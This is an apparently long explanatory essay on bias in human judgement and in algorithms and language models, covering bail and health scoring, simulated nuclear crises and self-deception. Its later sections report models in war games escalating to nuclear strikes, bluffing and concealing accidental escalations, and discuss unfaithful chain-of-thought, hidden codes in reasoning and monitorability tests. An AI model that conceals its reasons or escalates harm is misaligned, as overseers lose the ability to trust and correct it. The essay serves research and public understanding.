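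The imitation judge can remove inconsistency, because one judge's bad morning has no effect on a pattern learned from thousands of cases, but a prejudice that most judges share is part of that pattern and remains. Amazon had this problem with a tool it built to score job applicants' résumés. The company trained the tool on ten years of past résumés, most of them from men, and it systematically marked women down. Logg (2019), in *Using Algorithms to Understand the Biases in Your Organization*, compared blaming the tool with blaming a mirror for a bruise on one's forehead. She argued that the bias came from earlier hiring decisions and that the managers who made them should answer for it. This is a fair account of where the bias came from, but unlike a mirror, the tool also affects what happens next, because a company that relied on it would apply its past bias systematically to new applicants.

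The bail algorithm avoided this problem because it learned from what defendants did instead of what judges thought of them. Court records show who came to court. Hiring has no equally simple record of who would have been good at the job, and even a re-arrest partly reflects where the police were looking.

Other risk scores have compared much less well with human judgment. COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica concluded that it was biased against Black people, according to *Keeping Algorithms Fair* in Communications of the ACM. Dressel and Farid later gave 400 online volunteers short descriptions of real defendants, 50 each. The volunteers predicted correctly 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%, according to *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*. The New York result is therefore evidence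 about one well-built algorithm with a clear target, and a court that buys a different product can't assume the same gains.

### Cost as a stand-in for illness

The health software also had a well-defined target, but it was the wrong one. Health systems wanted to find the patients who most needed help with complicated illnesses, so the software gave each patient a risk score. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* explains that the software automatically identified patients at or above the 97th percentile for the extra-care programme and flagged those from the 55th to the 96th for possible enrolment, depending on what their doctors said.

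*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were sicker than white patients to whom the algorithm gave the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses. The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who received extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

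The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. Its cost predictions were accurate for both groups, according to SCAN Health Plan's slides on the study. But American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care, so the software underestimated how ill Black patients were relative to white patients.

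A small example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Three patients are competing for two places in a programme, and

predicted cost = number of chronic illnesses × yearly spending per illness.

| Patient | Chronic illnesses | Spending per illness | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5 | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| Ben | 5 | $1,200 | $6,000 |
| Carl | 4 | $2,000 | $8,000 |

Ben is as ill as Ann, but he lives far from a clinic and often goes without treatment. A program that ranks patients by the cost of their care gives the places to Ann and Carl. Ben would need seven illnesses to overtake Carl, who has four. More data won't help Ben, because the program already predicts his costs to the dollar. If the programmers rank patients by number of illnesses instead, the places go to Ann and Ben.

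When the researchers stopped the software from using cost as a proxy for need, the racial bias in predicting who needed extra care disappeared, according to a summary in Science, which published the study. The manufacturer also built a corrected version. The researchers offered health systems free help building unbiased replacements, and Mullainathan reported "many takers".

A better target can still be flawed. If Ben rarely sees a doctor, two of his illnesses may never enter his records, and a program that counts diagnoses will again underestimate how ill he is. The evidence is also narrow. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Obermeyer and colleagues warned that they had studied a single algorithm at a single academic medical centre, and that other uses of it might give different results.

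### Who looks for the bias, and who corrects it

Mullainathan's argument that algorithmic bias is easy to detect assumes that the investigator has access to the algorithm. The health researchers had its predictions, its input data, the goal its makers had set and records of the patients' later health, a "rare opportunity" according to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides. A patient whom the software passed over had none of this information and couldn't have known that a program had scored her too low. The published study didn't name the product, though Cerf and Waytz link it to UnitedHealth. Eight of the largest American health insurers declined to comment for Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

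Even complete access may not be enough if the outcomes are missing. The health researchers could count every patient's illnesses, whatever the score. But someone auditing a bail algorithm for racial bias doesn't know how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) develops new statistical methods to address this problem.

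Correcting a biased program also depends on people. Its owner has to want a better one, pay for it and agree on what it should aim at. Agreeing on the aim is difficult in hiring. Fortune (2019) reported on a study of 19 companies that sell software for automating recruitment. Its lead investigator, Manish Raghavan of Cornell University, accepted that these companies' customers might be hiring more diverse staff, but said that recommending more people doesn't guarantee recommending the right ones. Mullainathan made his optimism conditional on "proper regulation", a condition that his title and many people who quote it leave out. He said such regulation did not exist. He wanted companies to store the data they use to build and test their algorithms, and he wanted a well-funded agency with trained auditors to examine it.

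Some critics would still object even if the correction worked. Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019) divided the field into "bias-fixers", who included most large technology companies, and "bias-blockers", who thought AI had no place in some high-stakes decisions. A bias-blocker can accept that the health software was easy to correct and still object to letting a program decide who goes to jail. Cerf and Waytz cite research on managers who, when hiring or lending, mistakenly reject a biased algorithm in favour of people who are even more biased.

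A corrected algorithm also has to change what people do. The New York simulation assumes that judges would follow every recommendation, and Kleinberg and colleagues say that only trials in real courts can show the actual effect. In one such trial they describe, held in Philadelphia in 1981, experimenters randomly chose eight of sixteen judges to receive guidelines based on statistical predictions of who would fail to appear or be re-arrested. Across 1,920 cases, these judges' decisions matched the recommendations much more often than the other judges' did. They released more of the lowest-risk defendants and fewer of the highest-risk ones. But New York's judges already received a recommendation from a six-question checklist during the study years, and they seem to have given it only modest weight. That may have been sensible, since the checklist didn't predict very well.

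People can also bring their own bias to an accurate score, which an audit of the software alone would miss. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes an experiment in which judges read invented cases, some with a risk estimate attached. The estimate lowered the probability that they would jail an affluent defendant from 59.5% to 44.4%, but raised it for a relatively poor one from 45.8% to 61.2%. It therefore changed which defendant the judges were more likely to jail, from the affluent one to the poorer one.

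### Language models have no single variable to change

Changing one variable could correct the health software because it did only one task. A large language model uses the same billions of numbers to answer questions about hiring, medicine and family quarrels, and no line of code determines how it treats, say, older job applicants. One kind of bias researchers have found in these models is social bias, which means treating people differently because of their group. Xu, Zhu and Yan put nine models through 50,400 trials of ethical dilemmas that mentioned protected characteristics, and found significant bias in all nine. The models differed in which groups they favoured. Those with openly available code favoured marginalised groups more strongly, so applying the same correction to every model would make some of them worse.

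The other kind is cognitive bias. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with people in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. Their first study used 22 realistic dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. Some dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, and others set the best overall result against a moral rule. According to the preprint, Cheung's team gave the same dilemmas to GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, sometimes asking for advice and sometimes asking the model to answer as a research participant would.

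The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest was at stake. In the moral dilemmas, they endorsed inaction more often than the people did, showing a stronger omission bias. Omission bias is a preference for harm caused by doing nothing over harm caused by acting. Someone with this bias might refuse to approve a vaccine that would kill 10 people and save 1,000.

A second study, which had 490 participants in the preprint, found the same omission bias. Unlike the human participants, every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question. For example, a model may say no when a user asks whether she should report a colleague who is stealing, and no again when she asks whether she should keep quiet about him, which gives her opposite advice about the same act. PsyPost reported that these patterns appeared across different models, ways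 of prompting and types of dilemma. Maier told the site that people should not rely uncritically on such advice.

These results are evidence that a model trained on human text can be more biased than the people who wrote it. Bias in a popular model also matters more than the same bias in one person, because the model advises millions of users. However, all of these models are more than a year out of date, and GPT-4o was an exception, which shows that the tendency to answer "no" isn't inevitable.

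Experiments of this kind are also easy to get wrong. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's moral answers, and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements could not be accepted. Cheung and colleagues partly addressed this objection in their second study, because they varied the wording deliberately and treated its effect as a finding. But if a label can change the answer, it is hard to tell what the model's underlying bias is or whether retraining has removed it.

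Mullainathan's claim applies better to detecting bias in language models than to correcting it. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, built 30,000 tests for 30 cognitive biases and ran them on 20 models, and nobody could put a panel of judges through anything similar. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that developers can reduce social bias by balancing the training data, but that cognitive biases are harder to correct because they run throughout human language. Developers would also have to decide which biases to remove, since many mental shortcuts work well most of the time, such as a doctor's habit of suspecting a common illness before a rare one.

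Hiring would be a fair test of the whole claim, because the method already exists. Researchers could give a language model thousands of pairs of résumés a day that differ only in the name, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did with employers. The 50% gap from 2004 can't serve as the human baseline, because it is more than twenty years old and measures whether firms called back, whereas a model would produce a score or a shortlist. Today's recruiters would have to judge the same résumés for the same jobs. To find out which bias is easier to fix, the researchers would then need to repeat the test after the developer had tried to correct the model and the employer had tried to correct its recruiters, and compare how much each improved.

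## Nuclear crises played by people and by language models

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so researchers have no records of nuclear decisions comparable to New York's bail records. They rely instead on surveys and on war games, in which players act as leaders in an invented crisis. Cerf and Waytz also rely on war games for their claim that senior leaders lean towards catastrophic attacks, whereas AI nearly always chooses better.

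Their only source for the leaders' behaviour is a Financial Times article. No research paper on the games appears to be public, although newspapers have described Cerf's wider work on the subject. In 2018 he gave the Nuclear Threat Initiative a lecture called "Your Brain on Catastrophic Risk", according to Khaleej Times, and he later collaborated with the nonprofit PopTech. Deccan Herald's *Nuclear war could end the world* reports his main criticism of the launch system, that it assumes largely rational leaders. He suggested scanning presidents' brains to learn how each one makes decisions. He also criticised outdated launch protocols in The Jewish Chronicle's *Are we heading for Armageddon by accident?* (2023). These accounts explain why Cerf is worried but don't report what the leaders chose.

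In their 2023 article, Cerf and Waytz write that in most cases AI immediately picked the option that people settled on after more thought, which is one clue to what counted as a better choice. If so, the leaders could reach the right answer but decided too quickly, and more time might have helped them as much as an AI adviser.

### How people choose

Survey experiments provide a human baseline, but it depends heavily on the options people are given. According to The Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, many people choose "no launch" when it is one of the options. When it isn't, most choose some form of retaliation, even if they are deeply uneasy about it. A fair test would therefore have to give people and language models the same options.

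*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) raises the concern that the biases behind everyday choices, such as what to buy in a supermarket, also affect leaders in a nuclear crisis. That is plausible, but survey respondents have no advisers and are not responsible for the outcome, so their answers are only a rough guide to what a president would do.

War games are just as sensitive to their design. In the 1950s, mathematicians and social scientists at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the American military, built separate games about nuclear war. The mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while the social scientists held back. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) attributes the difference mainly to the realism of the social scientists' game, which engaged the players' emotions. However, the two groups also differed in training, so the comparison can't separate the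 effect of the game from that of the players.

### A crisis near Taiwan

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues gave people and language models the same game. They divided 214 national security experts into 48 teams. Each team acted as the US National Security Council during a confrontation near the Taiwan Strait between an American carrier group and many small Chinese militia vessels. The president's priorities, in order, were to protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalating the crisis.

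The game had two moves. In the first, the teams recommended a response and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. They then learned that the president had used the weapon regardless of their advice, and that a misfire had caused casualties among the Chinese crews. In the second, the teams responded to a China that wanted either to escalate or to keep the status quo. For comparison, the language models GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each wrote out the discussions and decisions of whole teams, in 80 simulated games per configuration.

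The players could choose from 21 actions over the two moves. The researchers found no significant difference from the experts on 16 of them for GPT-3.5, on 10 for GPT-4 and on 9 for GPT-4o. By this count, the oldest model looks the most human, but the count gives opening fire the same weight as increasing arms production. GPT-3.5 was also the most likely of the three to fire on Chinese vessels and to let the AI weapon operate fully automatically.

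The models were more aggressive than the experts in only some of their choices. In the first move, all three were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely than the experts to use the AI weapon for automated targeting. After the misfire, all three were more likely to recommend a surge in defence production.

When the researchers added the president's priorities to the briefing, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels, even though those priorities included avoiding escalation. The simulated advisers also agreed with each other too easily, in what the researchers called "farcical harmony". Describing the players as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" didn't significantly change their decisions. The simulations couldn't represent how one stubborn adviser in a real team might stop an attack.

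These results are now history. All three models are several generations old, and the game had no nuclear options.

### Twenty-one games between three models

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a game centred on nuclear weapons, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, based the two states loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more than five times as many warheads, and the other had a much larger army. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

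On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intended action, which could be a bluff, and then chose its actual one. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from a ladder of 30 options, an idea Payne took from the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. The program gave each option a number, but the models saw only verbal descriptions.

| Value | Options |
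|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
| 0 | Return all forces to their positions before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | Eleven diplomatic, economic and conventional military measures |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear signalling, forward deployment, a test explosion, a threat against enemy forces |
| 450 | A tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
| 575 and 725 | A nuclear attack on a homeland base; multiple tactical strikes |
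| 850 and 950 | Threats of a strategic strike, including one against major cities |
| 1000 | A nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

In 12 of the games, Payne set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. The other nine could run for 40 turns.

| Result | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline, against other models | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
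| Wins with a deadline, against other models | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Reached 450 or above | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Reached 850 or above | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Reached 1000 | 0% | 14% | 7% |

GPT-5.2 changed the most under a deadline. In open-ended games, the median of its highest moves was 175, the forward deployment of tactical nuclear weapons. With a deadline, it was 900. In one game about mineral deposits, the side that held more territory after turn 15 would win the entire concession. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, launched a limited nuclear strike and won.

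The deadline may not explain all of this, because the two sets of games also used different scenarios. The open-ended games were about alliances and rising powers. The deadline games included one in which an enemy was about to launch a first strike and another in which defeat meant the end of the regime. GPT-5.2 may have responded to those threats as well as to the deadline, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two. He mentions that GPT-5.2 held back in early rounds of the first-strike scenario without an enforced deadline. That supports his explanation, but he gives no figures for those rounds.

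Payne also built accidents into the game. Whenever a side chose 125 or above, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of raising that move by one to three steps. Only that side learned that the move was an accident. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, on 46 turns. No model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although Payne had prompted the models to consider doing so. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate.

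Accidents also caused two of the three all-out nuclear attacks. GPT-5.2 had chosen 950 in one game and 725 in the other, and the program raised both to 1000. In its reasoning for the 725, GPT-5.2 described strikes "strictly limited to military targets", but the accident turned them into an attack on cities. Gemini chose the third attack deliberately, on turn 4 of a first-strike game. Because Payne set the accident rate, these cases can't indicate how often real accidents would happen. The models' failure to explain the accidents is more informative, since the rules didn't force this failure.

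### What happened in 95% of the games

Press coverage of the tournament disagrees about what its best-known figure, 95%, measures. Tom's Hardware's *LLMs used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of AI war games* applied it to the use of tactical weapons, and Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) similarly reported such use in nearly all the simulations. King's College London's own news article, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applied it to signalling and called tactical use less common, but also quoted Payne as saying that tactical weapons were used in 95% of games.

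Payne gives both figures in the paper, and each corresponds to 20 of the 21 games. Both sides reached at least the signalling level in 20 games, and at least one side reached 450 or above in 20. The only game that stayed below 450 was GPT-5.2's game against itself, in which neither side went beyond signalling in 40 turns. Tactical use was less common than signalling when counted by player instead of by game. By the percentages in Payne's results, 41 of the 42 players (two per game) reached the signalling level and 32 reached 450.

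However, the label "tactical use" is misleading, because it covers every option at 450 or above, including the threats at 850 and 950. A side that threatened to destroy cities without firing anything would count as a user of tactical weapons. Payne reports three strategic threats made before anyone had crossed the tactical threshold. If these happened in three different games and no strike followed in any of them, at least one side fired nuclear weapons in 17 of the 21 games, or 81%. The true share therefore lies between 81% and 95%, so the press was right that nuclear use was the norm.

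Counting by game also hides how rare these moves were per turn. Payne lists 28 choices of 450 or above that were followed by another turn, which he needed to measure the opponent's response. If both sides also chose such a move on the last turn of every game, that would add 42, for a maximum of 70 out of roughly 650 choices, or 11%.

### Rules that rewarded escalation

The tournament's scoring is the strongest reason to doubt that it shows how AI would behave in a real crisis. On each turn, the side that chose the higher-numbered option gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two numbers, and a lead of five points won the game. Civilian deaths didn't affect the score. A one-sided attack on the enemy's cities could win, and the game counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose 1000 on the same turn.

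A single bold move could therefore greatly improve a side's position. In the game Claude played against itself, one side was 3.95 points behind on turn 5. On turn 7 it threatened its opponent's cities while the opponent threatened only military forces, a gap of 500 on the escalation ladder, and it won.

Payne's briefings also discouraged restraint. In the first-strike scenario, he told the models that the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation", and in the alliance scenario, that backing down would make partners defect. Making a concession in the game also usually meant losing ground, so it is much less puzzling than Payne suggests that no model ever chose any of the eight concessions. He found this "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming".

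To the narrower criticism that the Cold War setting steered the models towards Cold War behaviour, Payne replies that each model played very differently with the same states and scenarios. This also partly answers the objection about scoring. GPT-5.2 had the same incentives as the other models in the open-ended games, but it held back and lost all four it played against them, so the rules can't fully explain how the models played. A fairer test would include games that a player can also win through restraint.

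It would also need human players. No people played Payne's game, and experts might have used nuclear weapons under the same rules, as RAND's mathematicians did under the rules of their own game. Payne offers two explanations for why the models' behaviour differs from the real record since 1945. The models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, or the record may be too short, and people may never have faced enough pressure to break the taboo on using nuclear weapons.

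Some evidence suggests that people and models escalate in similar circumstances. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes AI simulations in which a side tended to turn to nuclear weapons when it was about to lose a conventional war in the region, rather than when the state itself was near collapse. The author had reached similar conclusions from tabletop exercises.

Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* argues that AI might have started a war in three past crises in which people held back. In one, Soviet forces readied real nuclear weapons after mistaking dummy warheads in an exercise for real ones. American general Leonard Perroots realised what was happening and advised his superiors not to respond in kind. The argument is speculative, since nobody asked an AI system at the time. Testing it now would be hard because today's language models may have learned from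 their training text how those crises ended.

### One decision at a time

Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI removed the scoring. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) reports how eight models answered separate multiple-choice questions about what a country should do. Two international relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about building nuclear weapons, preventing their spread or limiting them. The researchers varied the country and the wording to make 9,514 prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times.

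The escalation questions offered five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force. Every model chose to use nuclear force in under 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. The models chose nuclear threats much more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

These results seem to contradict Payne's, especially for GPT-5.2, which took part in both studies. Part of the difference is that a player in a long crisis has many chances to launch. If each choice carries a probability *p* of nuclear use, the probability of at least one use in *n* choices is

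1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, which gives two players 32 choices. With *p* at 2%, the formula gives a 48% chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon. The choices in a real crisis wouldn't be independent, since one strike makes another more likely, but the example shows how a rare recommendation can lead to frequent use. The 48% is still below Payne's figure, so his scoring and briefings probably account for some of the difference.

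The models' answers were also unstable. All five answers matched on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, the same model chose a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. An official could therefore get opposite advice by asking the same model the same question twice. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers on escalation but also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of cases.

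Changing the country affected the share of nuclear options more than adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike. Averaged across the models, the share was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. The added sentences raised it by at most 8 percentage points, and the increase was significant for only three of the eight models. The differences between countries don't necessarily reflect prejudice, because countries have different nuclear policies, and Pakistan openly threatens early use to deter a conventional attack.

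Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers, so the benchmark can't show whether experts would have been more cautious or more consistent than the models. They recommend that researchers put the same scenarios to experts, which would also test Cerf and Waytz's claim better than anything now public.

### Trusting a machine's warning

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. But a person who decides with a machine's help may still show automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when there is good reason to doubt it. In September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported a launch of American missiles, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, resisted this bias and correctly judged the warning to be a false alarm.

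Even a very accurate system can give mostly false warnings if real attacks are rare enough. If a system detects every attack but gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and an attack comes on one day in 100,000, then over 100,000 days it would give about 100 false alarms and one true one. An officer who believed every warning would be wrong about 99% of the time. The officer needs independent evidence, and a second AI system that relies on the same satellites wouldn't provide it.

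The European Leadership Network (2026) warned that AI decision-support systems can add their own biases to human misjudgement. The network built a prototype simulation of a nuclear crisis, with uncertain information and AI-assisted inputs, and tried it at a workshop that included military advisers.

One experiment tested a remedy for automation bias in simulated decisions about nuclear weapons. Some participants first went through a simulated crisis in which an AI adviser failed catastrophically. Afterwards they seemed to rely more on their own reasoning and to examine the AI's advice more critically. Adding such an exercise to military training would be inexpensive, but officers who have learned to doubt a machine may also ignore it when it is right.

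The experimenter also had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 make the decisions. Both old models behaved much like the human participants overall, but they launched nuclear weapons more readily, and their explanations for doing so did not reliably give the real reasons.

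## Self-deception in people and the stated reasoning of AI models

A person who gives a false reason for a decision may be lying, or he may believe it. If the belief is convenient and he has evidence against it, he is deceiving himself. Self-deception makes bad decisions hard to correct. A minister who sincerely thinks he started a war for his country's sake will reject any suggestion that he did it to win an election. Two writers on AI have argued that a machine need not have this weakness, but they wrote long before today's language models existed, so their argument needs testing on those models.

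### Why evolution might favour honest mistakes

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length design for a benevolent AI, Yudkowsky (2001) explained self-deception as a product of evolution. He imagined four equally competent people who wanted to be a tribal chief twenty thousand years ago.

| Candidate | Real motive | Claim about own ability | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| The frank one | The perks, which he admits | None | Nobody has a reason to support him |
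| The modest one | The good of the tribe | As good as anyone else | She has nothing special to promise |
| The sincere boaster | The good of the tribe | Far better than the others, which he wrongly believes | None |
| The liar | The perks | Better than the others, which she doesn't believe | The tribe is good at detecting lies |

A boaster who believes his own claims wins the most support, because he can make big promises without lying. Over many generations, competition for support favours people who overrate themselves and believe they want power for the good of others.

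An AI designed by engineers has no such ancestors. Yudkowsky argued that it would be no more likely to slant its beliefs in its own favour than in favour of a tadpole in a puddle. He conceded that a malfunction might fix on part of the AI's own mind more often than on a tadpole. He said AI systems that engineers breed through a kind of artificial evolution would develop the human bias only if they competed and cooperated with each other, could lie, and had something like a face, an outward sign of their beliefs that is hard to fake. He thought this combination couldn't arise by accident.

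In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) listed similar weaknesses among human handicaps. One is socially motivated thinking, such as expecting to succeed because confidence attracts allies. Another is what he called human-centric bias, the habit of treating every mind as human, as people do when they imagine God or an AI. He suggested that an AI might never have socially motivated biases, although it might at first understand people poorly. He also warned that many of a digital mind's advantages, including the ability to overcome bias, depend on its being easy to understand and modify.

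Neither writer meant this as a reason to worry less about AI. Sotala's paper is about how digital minds might become more powerful than humanity, and he thought a mind without socially motivated thinking could be "immensely more effective" at finding the truth. An AI that never deceives itself would know its own motives, but those motives may still be bad, and being better at finding the truth would then make it more dangerous.

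### Trivers's theory and the trouble with lie detection

Both arguments follow a theory that the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed in his 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. Animals gain by deceiving one another, so evolution favours those that can spot deceit. A person who knows he is lying may give himself away with a strained voice or a nervous glance. Evolution therefore also favours people who keep some facts and motives unconscious, because someone who doesn't know he is deceiving others shows none of these signs.

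Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The Evolution and Psychology of Self-Deception*, proposed two more benefits of self-deception. Someone who believes what they are saying avoids the mental effort of keeping up a conscious lie. People also punish an honest mistake less harshly than a lie.

One objection is that the theory depends on people being good at catching liars, and experiments suggest they aren't. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled earlier experiments and found that people correctly told lies from truths 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. If others rarely catch liars, a liar gains little by believing his own lies, and acting on false beliefs still harms him.

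Von Hippel and Trivers answered that most of these experiments involve strangers who have little to lose and can't question each other, whereas people in a small tribe knew each other for years and had much more at stake. The defence is reasonable, but nobody can run the experiment on the people in whom self-deception would have evolved.

If people flatter themselves because evolution favored sincere boasting, there is no reason to expect the same of a machine without that history. But if the cause is partly limited memory and attention, a machine with limits of its own may make similar mistakes. Sotala noted that more intelligent people tend to be less overconfident, which suggests that limited computing power explains at least some human bias.

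### How well people know their own reasons

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes experiments in which people were wrong about why they had done something. In one, 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but their position on the table strongly affected which one shoppers chose. Only 12% chose the pair on the far left, 17% chose the second, 31% chose the third, and 40% chose the one on the far right. No shopper gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked.

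Nisbett and Bellows compared people's reports of what influenced their judgments with outsiders' guesses. Students read a file about a woman applying for a job, and the researchers varied details such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee during the interview. The students rated her on four qualities and said how much each detail had influenced them. Other people, who hadn't read the file, guessed how much such details would influence someone. The students' reports closely matched these guesses, but both were accurate only for ratings of her intelligence. People therefore seem to explain many of their judgments with common-sense theories that a stranger could apply equally well.

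In experiments on "choice blindness", people even explain choices they never made. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first such experiment. Participants saw pairs of women's faces and chose the more attractive one. The experimenter handed them the picture they had chosen and asked for their reasons. In 3 of the 15 trials, he used a card trick to hand them the rejected picture instead. Participants missed 87% of these swaps at the time, and 70% remained undetected after the experiment. Some participants justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had.

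The made-up reasons also sounded like the real ones, with no significant difference in how certain, specific, emotional or complex they were, according to *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*. Other experimenters have since found choice blindness with consumer products and moral decisions. Forgetting the original choice isn't enough to produce it, according to *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*.

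However, participants may notice more than they report. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* presents evidence from people's pupils and behaviour that they can detect a swap covertly. A participant who notices a swap but says nothing, perhaps out of politeness, is knowingly making up the reasons she then gives.

These experiments are better evidence that people don't know their own reasons than that they deceive themselves. Trivers's theory is about errors that benefit the person who makes them, and the shoppers gained nothing by denying the effect of position. People's opinions of their own fairness fit the theory better. In a sample of more than 600 Americans, over 85% believed they were less biased than the average American, and only one person believed they were more biased.

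### What access to a model makes possible

AI is clearly more transparent than people in the first sense, access. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training and uses to compute its answers. Anyone who has them can copy the model, examine it and run it as often as they like, and the model starts each run with no memory of earlier ones. Nobody can restore a judge's brain to its state before a hearing and repeat the hearing with one detail changed.

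Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used this advantage to find the causes of strange behaviour in language models. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B explained a short program that picks random numbers. In 26 of 30 runs, it gave the range of one instruction as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. Renaming the two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 of 30 runs, so the original names had caused the mistake. A full investigation like this costs about one or two dollars.

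Nisbett and Wilson could show that the position of the stockings influenced shoppers on average, but not that it had influenced any particular shopper, because they couldn't erase her memory of the first choice and have her choose again with the stockings in a different order.

In practice, often only the developer has this access. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) explain that companies may be reluctant to share even a model's raw reasoning text, partly because competitors could train their own models on it. Davies and Bearman recommend giving access to qualified outsiders, such as governments and accredited researchers.

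### What interpretability tools can read

The second sense of transparency is understanding a model's weights, which takes more than having access to them. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a model mean. Many of their tools analyze activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes a text. A sparse autoencoder breaks these down into separate features, each with a short description. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations, and a natural-language autoencoder describes them in ordinary sentences.

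Karvonen and colleagues tested whether these three tools help predict what a model will do. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript of another model's behaviour and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked how likely the change was to alter the behaviour. The researchers had already made each change and sampled new answers, so they knew the result. They counted a change as effective if it shifted the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if the shift was 15 points or less. In some trials, Opus could also consult one of the tools up to five times.

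None of the tools improved the predictions for either model under study, even when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions instead of Opus. The tools usually picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the effective changes. A brain scan would have the same limitation if it showed that a shopper had registered where the stockings lay and how good they looked, but not whether their position had affected her judgment.

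Karvonen had helped develop activation oracles, so the result counts against his own earlier work. It is also narrow. The same kinds of tool do help auditors find hidden quirks that researchers have trained into a model. The two models studied were small, and the rules allowed the tools to read activations but not change them. Changing them could reveal more about causes, but it would also come close to running the experiment whose result Opus had to predict. For now, these tools are better at detecting what information a model has registered than at explaining why it gave a particular answer.

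### The hint experiment

The third sense of transparency is truthful self-report. Unlike a person who recalls their reasoning afterward, many models write theirs out before they answer, in what researchers call a chain of thought. This text is useful as an explanation only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer.

Davies and Bearman describe three ways in which a model's stated reasoning can be unfaithful. The model may settle on an answer first and then write a justification for it. It may need the extra text as room for computation that the words don't describe. The text may also contain a hidden code.

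Researchers test for after-the-fact justification by giving a model a hint:

1. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. They ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. If the model switches to the professor's answer, they conclude that the hint influenced it.
4. They check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

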